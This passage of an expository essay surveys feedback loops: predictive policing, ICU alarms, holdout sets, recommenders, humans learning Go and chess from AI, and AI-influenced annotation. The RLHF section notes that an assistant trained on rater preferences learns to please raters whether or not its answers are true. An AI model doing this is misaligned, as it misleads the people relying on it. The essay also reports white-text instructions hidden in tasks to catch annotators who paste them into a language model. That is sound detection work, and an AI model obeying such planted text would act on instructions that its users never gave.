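In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this problem in crime-forecasting software. Police send patrols to the areas with the highest forecasts, officers record the crimes they discover there, and those records train the next forecast. At the time, police in Los Angeles and other US cities used one such program, PredPol, which relied only on past incident records.

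### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues represent the records as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball is a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball is one in area B. A single officer follows the same routine every day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
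3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for area A and the chance that the officer goes there. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 30 red and 10 black, the final share averages 75% and usually lies between about 60% and 87%. More patrols do not correct the error, because most of them go to the area that already has more records.

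If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, so B should receive 52.4% of patrols but ends up with 100%. But by a rough calculation from the same rules, B's share takes about 134,000 patrol-days to reach 60% if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. When crime rates are this close, the starting records matter much more in practice than the difference in crime.

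Starting records can greatly exaggerate the difference between areas. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use based on public health data. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. In the simulations, which also removed old balls at random, the first area ended up with all the patrols, although its share of estimated drug use would have justified only 61%.

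Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols, so they limit the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a final share of 53.6% in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, and gives the first Oakland area about 66%. These errors are much smaller, but the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

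### Dividing crimes by patrols

Suppose that two areas, A and B, have equal crime and that officers find one incident per 10 patrol-days in each. A receives 300 patrol-days and B receives 100, so the records contain 30 incidents in A and 10 in B. If police allocate patrols by a forecast based on these counts, A will again receive 75% of them, and the next records will appear to confirm the forecast. Dividing each count by patrol-days gives 0.1 incidents per patrol-day in both areas, which matches their equal crime.

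Ensign and colleagues' correction has the same effect. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball is of the other colour. With 75% of balls red, this keeps a quarter of A's 30 incidents and three quarters of B's 10, or 7.5 from each on average. Police could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the patrols in its area. Either way, they can correct the data before entering them and do not need to change the software. In year-long simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right shares.

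The correction fails if an area gets no patrols. B's rate is then zero incidents divided by zero patrol-days, and no weight can recover crimes that nobody recorded. Having very few patrols is also a problem, because 10 patrol-days at a 10% discovery rate will yield no incidents about 35% of the time. Police could avoid both problems by regularly sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas regardless of the forecast.

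The correction also fails if nobody logged how much patrol time each area received because of the forecast. Suppose the duty roster lists 200 patrol-days for each area, but officers followed the forecast instead and spent 300 in A and 100 in B. Dividing incidents by the rostered days gives 0.15 per patrol-day in A and 0.05 in B, so A appears to have three times as much crime. Even an accurate log of patrol-days would not show changes in behaviour, such as officers stopping more people in an area because it was forecast to be dangerous.

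### Correct warnings that look false

A patrol forecast tends to produce records that support it, but a useful hospital alarm can have the opposite effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, so the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

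In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alarm sounds for 90 of them and for 100 other patients. Staff respond to the alarms and prevent 60 of the 90 deteriorations.

| Measure | If staff had ignored the alarm | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by deterioration | 90 of 190 (47%) | 30 of 190 (16%) |
| Deteriorations preceded by an alarm | 90 of 100 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
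| Deteriorations among patients without an alarm | 10 of 810 (1%) | 10 of 810 (1%) |

The alarm is the same in both columns, but the records make it look much worse. If developers retrain the alarm on those records, the next version will underestimate the risk for patients like the 60 whom staff saved and may not sound for them.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alarm prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding 60 to the 30 recorded deteriorations restores the correct figure of 90 out of 190. The hospital can estimate the 60 from how many additional patients staff treated and the effect of treatment on such patients. The method worked in simulations, but it requires researchers to have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and it assumes the model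 affects staff only by sounding an alarm.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens to later models. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems to predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results for three scenarios.

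| What the hospital does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then develops a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm. According to HealthDay (2023), the researchers held sensitivity, the share of cases the model catches, at 90%. The models that lost specificity therefore raised more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths.

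In the second scenario, the hospital has never used a mortality model, but its data are already distorted. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a warning about one condition, such as sepsis, may also prevent a death. A hospital would therefore need to know which patients any of its models had affected, and Vaid recommends that health systems track this.

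Other predictions help bring about the outcome they predict, like the false alarms in Adam and colleagues' simulations. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO these patients die, and the retrained model lowers its estimate of their chance to 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients, and that a drop in measured accuracy may mean its use is helping them.

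### Alarms and scores in use

Some hospital alarms change treatment. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses passed about 55% of a sepsis model's alerts to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics on time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, cites a before-and-after study in which a deep-learning sepsis model was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths. The evidence on deaths is not randomised, but if such alarms save lives, some of the deaths they correctly predicted will not appear in the records.

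Scotland's SPARRA score shows how this could affect a later version. Every month, Public Health Scotland calculates the score for almost the whole population to predict each person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners (GPs) have had access to version 3 since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on health records from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already act on version 3 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If GPs kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, version 4 may have learned that such patients are at low risk.

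Liley and colleagues suggest showing GPs the higher of the two scores. This is slightly less accurate but avoids replacing a correct high score with one that is too low. They did not measure how much version 3 had changed admissions, so the distortion remains a possibility. Their remedy also relies on version 3's formula, which has not changed since 2012.

Researchers rarely know why a model performs worse in use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in the accuracy of a model that predicts death after surgery. But the patients differed from those in the original data, so the model's effect on treatment may not have caused the fall.

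An alarm can also repeat what staff already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use in many countries, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to recognise the clinicians' suspicion. A doctor who treats its alarm as a second opinion may therefore be counting their own judgement twice.

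Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts in 2023. Alerts that staff ignore change few outcomes, so they do little to distort the model's own records. The model's measured performance can still depend on how staff use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the model's second version at one regional health system and accounted for staff muting repeated alerts. With muting included, the model scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, probably because early false alarms led to muting when later alarms would have been useful.

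None of these studies followed an alarm through retraining and traced its new errors to its earlier warnings, so the size of that effect in real hospitals is unknown. Vaid and colleagues' figures are estimates from simulations.

### Patients without a score

A hospital can get cleaner data by withholding the score from a random group of patients and retraining only on them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this group a holdout set. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score did not exist. Retraining on patients who had a score but received no treatment would work less well, because the score helped determine which patients went untreated.

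Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk for women with high scores, so a model retrained on everyone would underestimate the risk for similar women. A holdout set avoids this error, but some women in it may not get aspirin they need.

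The total harm to patients depends on how many are held out. In an invented example, each held-out patient suffers one unit of harm from going without a score. Each of the other patients suffers 100 units divided by the number held out, because of errors in the new score. In a population of one million, holding out 1,000 people causes about 101,000 units of harm, mostly from errors in the new score. Holding out 100,000 causes the same total, mostly because so many people go without a score. Total harm is lowest, at about 20,000 units, when 10,000 people are held out.

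Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of using holdout sets grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. If the population is 1,000 times larger, the cost is at most about 100 times higher, compared with 1,000 times higher for a method that leaves a constant average error in the scores. They argue that refusing to use a holdout set can therefore be the less ethical choice.

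Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) write in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that holdout sets are not yet standard in medicine. Choosing patients at random gives a representative sample, but asking for their consent would probably bias it, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in one place the same care but makes it depend on where people live. Ansari and colleagues add that once staff rely on a tool, withholding its output may put patients at risk.

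Doctors treating held-out patients may also have seen the score for other patients. If they keep making a machine's errors when it is absent, as people did in the tissue experiments, they will make those errors with held-out patients too. Holding out hospitals that have never used the score would reduce this problem.

Hospitals can also measure an alarm's effect without withholding it from anyone who qualifies. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above and just below the alarm's threshold. If the alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% should be similar in other respects, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alarm. The method can handle models that developers update during the study, but it is most reliable for patients near the threshold.

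### Ratings without recommendations

Online platforms have a similar problem, since a user's high rating of a film may reflect the user's taste, the platform's recommendation, or both. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover the ratings people would have given without recommendations. They used a single table of ratings and had no record of what the platform had recommended.

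In their model, the platform recommends items similar to those a user already rates highly, and users accept recommendations with a constant probability, α. The resulting ratings then influence further recommendations. This strengthens existing patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like the same group of films. If a pattern's original strength is s, its observed strength is:

observed strength = s / (1 − αs²)

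Sinha and colleagues solve this equation for s. If α is 1, an observed strength of 0.1 becomes 0.099, while an observed strength of 2 becomes 0.78. The method therefore attributes a larger share of strong patterns than of weak ones to recommendations.

It also assumes that recommendations leave users' average ratings roughly unchanged and are not strong enough to dominate their tastes. True preferences stay fixed in the model, so it cannot represent an association effect such as someone coming to like westerns because the platform kept recommending them.

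The method classified 4% to 5% of ratings as influenced in two collections of joke ratings that had no recommender, 27% at Netflix, and 28% to 38% in three versions of the MovieLens film data. For a music website, the figure was 15% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% when they could not. These differences are in the expected direction, but the 11% suggests that the method classifies some ratings as influenced even without such feedback. Nobody knows the true figure for Netflix.

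Pedreschi and colleagues use the term "coevolution" to describe how people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They describe an experiment by Huszár and colleagues in which Twitter showed some users posts in reverse-chronological order and others a personalised feed. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones. The users with the chronological feed were a holdout group, although they could still see posts by people whose own feeds were personalised.

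The Twitter experiment measured how the recommender changed what people saw, but not how their responses changed the recommender. Pedreschi and colleagues note that platforms own most of the relevant data and rarely release it, and that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

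## Go and chess machines trained without human games

Some of the strongest Go and chess machines never learned from human games. If such a machine and a human player use the same strategy, the machine did not get it from human play. Either each found the strategy independently, or it passed from the machine to people. Influence is harder to trace with Netflix, which learns from its users' ratings. When its recommendations match their tastes, either could have shaped the other.

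### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The AI company DeepMind built several Go programs called AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes four versions, of which only AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human games.

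| Program | Learned from human games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start of training | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training; a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
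| AlphaZero | No | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40; lost none of 100 chess games to the champion program Stockfish |

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It searched through continuations before each move, and training then adjusted its neural network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger. This is a feedback loop, since each version learned from games earlier versions had played. But the rules determine who won each game, so AlphaGo Zero had a ground truth that the firm in Sühr and colleagues' model lacked.

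For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

Although it trained without human games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings and played them frequently during training. Anyone who saw only those openings could easily have concluded that AlphaZero had studied human games.

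### Similar moves before the machines existed

Timing helps to separate independent discovery from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes replaying 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's moves matched the players' moves more often in more recent games. Most of these players lived before any such machine existed, and the program had not learned from their games, so the long rise reflects independent discovery. The players and the program could arrive at the same moves because the rules of Go make some moves better than others. The match rate then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public, which suggests that players had begun to copy it.

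Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, uses self-taught machines as a natural experiment to test whether human openings are an accident of history. The study measures how much the mix of first and second moves changed from one period to the next in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. A map of the first 50 moves showed no new clusters of openings. Beheim concludes that people and machines had largely converged. However, the study excluded games that involved machines, so this conclusion depends partly on how little people's play changed once they could learn from machines.

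People can also invent a strategy that a machine later makes popular. Beheim notes that a rare opening, in which White plays its first stone on the 3-3 point near a corner, disappeared during the internet era and reappeared after AlphaGo. Searching for the earliest game with this opening would correctly trace it to a human player, but would not explain why professionals started playing it again.

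Players also influence one another. In 1996 the celebrated professional Go Seigen criticised a popular move with a respectable win rate, and professionals soon stopped playing it. If one leading player learned a strategy from a machine today, others could adopt it without using the machine.

The year of AlphaGo's victory is also a poor dividing line. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its level before the rise. Professionals since 2016 have played with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

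Tension in Go games began rising years before 2016, so simply comparing games from before and after that year would make AlphaGo appear to have started the rise. Cerioli and colleagues note that the early rise coincided with progress in older Go programs. But those programs had reached only a strong amateur level, so professionals probably had little to learn from them. Online play and game databases were also changing how people studied. Higher tension does not always mean more skilful play. Random moves produced more tension than professional play for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters.

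### Korean professionals with and without access

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found a natural comparison group among South Korean professionals doing military service, who had little time to study and no powerful computers. They analysed about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they calculated:

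Human-AI gap = win probability after the machine's move − win probability after the player's move

Leela Zero chose the machine's move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's own. If those chances were 55% and 52%, the gap is three percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 points. The scoring machine has to be much stronger than the players, because the estimates of a machine of similar strength would not show whether an unfamiliar move was an improvement.

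Professionals are not allowed to consult a machine during a tournament game, so these records show their unaided judgement. The gap alone does not show whether a player learned from a machine or followed its advice during the game. One professional who later admitted using AI in an online match had an average gap of 1.0 points in that match, compared with 2.4 in her other games.

Shin and colleagues compared Go players who had access to AI with players in the army. Between AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and Leela Zero's release in October 2017, the gap in players' first 50 moves fell from its pre-match level by 0.08 points more among those with access, which could be due to chance (standard error 0.13). After the release, the difference was 0.28 points (standard error 0.09). Army service had no reliable effect on the gap in 2015, before these machines existed, so service alone is unlikely to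 explain the result.

The researchers conclude that players learned from seeing the machine's reasoning, not just its moves. AlphaGo's developers had published only its moves, whereas tools built on Leela Zero also showed candidate moves, estimates of each player's chances and replies to alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that access to the tools helped. The 95% confidence interval for the first period runs from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.18, so it includes the effect found later. Players could also test their own positions against Leela Zero as often as they liked, and this extra practice may have mattered as much as seeing its reasoning.

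Army service also separated players from colleagues who were studying the machines, so the 0.28-point difference combines what players learned directly from AI with what they learned from one another.

Leela Zero was one of the programs players learned from, and it also scored their moves. If players copied moves that Leela Zero favored but that were no better than the human alternatives, the gap between their moves and the program's would still shrink. The gap reflects playing strength to some extent, since winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 points compared with 3.88). Scoring the games with a separately trained program would be a stronger check on whether players improved.

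*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes similar findings by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was fairly stable until a free engine appeared in 2017, then improved by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more.

### Memorised moves and new positions

Players could improve their openings just by memorising the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues found that play improved mainly in the first 50 moves, with no obvious change in moves 51 to 140. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because early positions recur from game to game and later ones rarely do. But players may also have understood the machine's ideas and found them easier to apply on an emptier board.

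A 2023 study by Shin and another group of colleagues examined novelty in seven decades of professional play. Beheim reports that they found a marked increase in new opening moves between 2018 and 2021, along with better decisions. According to Bilalić and colleagues, new moves were also associated with higher quality after the strong programs appeared. The researchers suggest that AI may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But novelty alone does not rule out memorisation, since a move memorised from a machine can be new to the record of human games.

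Testing players on unfamiliar positions is more informative because they cannot have memorised the answers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, after teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

### Finding a concept and teaching it

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, the numbers that its network computes for each chess position. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. At each step, the weights had to satisfy:

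v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so a concept that helps explain AlphaZero's choice should score at least as high along the preferred sequence as along the worse one. Where AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured solutions with few non-zero weights, to leave out irrelevant information.

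The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. The earlier version learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so studying a stronger player did not explain all of the benefit.

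To select for novelty, the researchers kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's play better than the human games in the sample, but a person may still have thought of it before.

In one example, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness, but this combination of ideas was unfamiliar.

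Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

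The origin of the solutions the grandmasters studied is unusually clear. The researchers chose them, and AlphaZero had worked them out without human games, so the grandmasters were not simply getting human ideas back from a machine.

It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The study had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They had controlled for general effects of training in the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions. They could do the same for people by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, or by testing the grandmasters on concepts they had not been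 taught.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts once, no set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error below about 0.3. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

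### What people built into the machines

A program trained without human games still depends on human choices. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a scoring method, and a network suited to the board's grid and symmetries. They also chose the search method, although they set its parameters by testing what made the program play best. These choices gave the program no examples of good moves, but they did affect which strategies it could find.

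The rules of Go have changed in response to human play. In the 1920s and 1930s, players began giving White extra points for moving second, and the standard amount later rose from 4.5 to 6.5. According to Beheim, White could then play less aggressively, and Black had to play less defensively. A person and a machine that both adapt to such a rule may arrive at the same strategy without either copying the other.

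### Why few joint decisions allow this test

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one exactly. Silver and colleagues say their approach is most directly suited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see everything. For a similar reason, the knapsack machines did not need human examples.

A bank cannot simulate an applicant's life under each possible decision. It could train a machine on repayments instead of its officers' decisions, but past human decisions would still determine which examples were in the training data (the selective labels problem). The bank also has no equivalent of a superhuman Go program for judging whether an officer who now decides differently has improved. Language models resemble AlphaGo Zero even less, because developers train them on human text.

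Go also has centuries of game records from before the machines, which provide a baseline of unaided human judgement that recent games cannot. A new program trained on professional games from after 2017 would also be trained on strategies that the players had learned from earlier machines.

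## Annotators who correct a machine's suggestions

Developers pay people, known as annotators, to judge questions that no rule settles, such as whether a chatbot gave good advice or a comment is offensive. Many annotators now see a machine's answer before they give their own, so a new machine may learn from judgments that an earlier one influenced.

### How developers use human labels and ratings

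A classifier learns directly from annotators' labels, whereas a chat assistant first learns from large amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true.

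Developers usually collect such feedback on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, according to *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). When the AI company Anthropic collected feedback this way in 2022, it removed only a few annotators, for very poor work, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). But a crowd's errors cancel out only if its members make different mistakes, and annotators who all see the same suggestion may all make the same mistake.

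### Checking figures in company reports

In pre-annotation, a machine suggests a label and an annotator accepts or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants, who checked greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Participants saw each table with a figure for one year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and deliberately included errors like those language models make. Experts had already established the correct answers.

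The researchers varied three conditions independently, which gave eight groups. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

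People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference was not reliable once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Both scores were not far above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting all seven suggestions. The extra work mainly changed the kind of error in the labels, with more of the machine's mistakes left in and fewer new ones added by annotators.

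Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a reliable effect. The bonus was small and most people could not win it. Wrong early suggestions could reduce trust only if participants noticed the errors.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the machine's errors and rejected more of its correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. Participants who did not take the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers who check their own systems may also overlook errors because they view AI favourably.

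Accuracy varied most with the type of suggestion. The last column of the table shows how often a majority of five annotators would be right if they judged independently at the observed rates.

| Suggested figure | Annotators who judged it correctly | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 96% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% | 92% |
| Invalid under the task's rules | 31% | 18% |
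| Correct, but only an expert would know why | 21% | 7% |

Voting would remove most of the errors annotators usually notice, but it would let through even more of the errors they usually miss. The experiment had only ten tables, so each of these rates depends on very few examples.

### The same texts with and without suggestions

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how much the suggestions changed the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group. Participants read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

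Without suggestions, these majority labels had a 40% overlap with those of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators did not work faster with suggestions, but some of their time went to rating how helpful the suggestions were, which the task required.

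The researchers then graded the models against the majority labels, as developers often do. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. Although the models' answers were the same in both comparisons, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

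Suggestions also changed the picture of the community that emerged from the labels. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators with suggestions found 19. Since the themes are partly a matter of interpretation, some of the added labels may have been improvements. Comparing GPT-4 with another model would not show whether they were, because models can share an interpretation that people do not. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (0.62) than they matched the unaided annotators' (0.44).

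### What the next machine would learn

Neither experiment retrained a machine, so the effect on the next version is an inference. If developers trained it on single annotators' labels with the error rates that Beck and colleagues found, it would tend to give similar cases their most common label, as the network in the faces experiment did. It would learn to avoid choosing the wrong year, since annotators had corrected about 77% of those errors. But 69% of the figures that broke the rules would remain in the labels, so the machine would match the labels best by accepting such figures every time.

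Retraining would then correct the errors annotators notice and reinforce the ones they miss. If developers tested the new machine on labels from the same process, it would appear better than it was. The problem is smaller if errors are random, because a machine cannot learn a rule from them. But Beck and colleagues cite a study in which the errors that remained after pre-annotation were more systematic than the errors people made working alone.

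### Annotators who use language models unasked

Annotators may also consult a machine without the developers' knowledge. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported the estimate, as the classifier identified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

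Later estimates depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected language model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Pasted text was one of the more reliable signs, but they had no proof of who had written any answer. The rates may also differ for people who only select labels instead of answering a survey.

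The problem has also appeared in the ratings that developers use for training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that an annotator used a language model during a pilot in which people chose between two AI-written research plans. The researchers then banned the practice and hid instructions in white text, which a language model would receive if an annotator pasted the whole task into it.

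Researchers often don't know whether this has happened in their own data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers said they had seen machine-written ones. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Of those 44, 57% had excluded suspect answers and 14% had kept some without special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

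Safeguards against annotators using AI help only partly. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study on well-being posts, prohibited AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged annotators who copied text. It still acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and suspected none of using it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which lowered answer quality.

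Copying from a language model is harder to detect in multiple-choice labels than in written answers, because labels have no writing style. Agreement with the model is poor evidence of copying, since a careful annotator will often agree with it too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models agree with the original human annotators about as often as those annotators agree with one another, and more often than crowd workers do.

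Zhang and colleagues instead measure whether workers agree about anything that the language model's answers do not already explain. The requester has a language model answer the same questions, groups the questions by its answer, and calculates within each group:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

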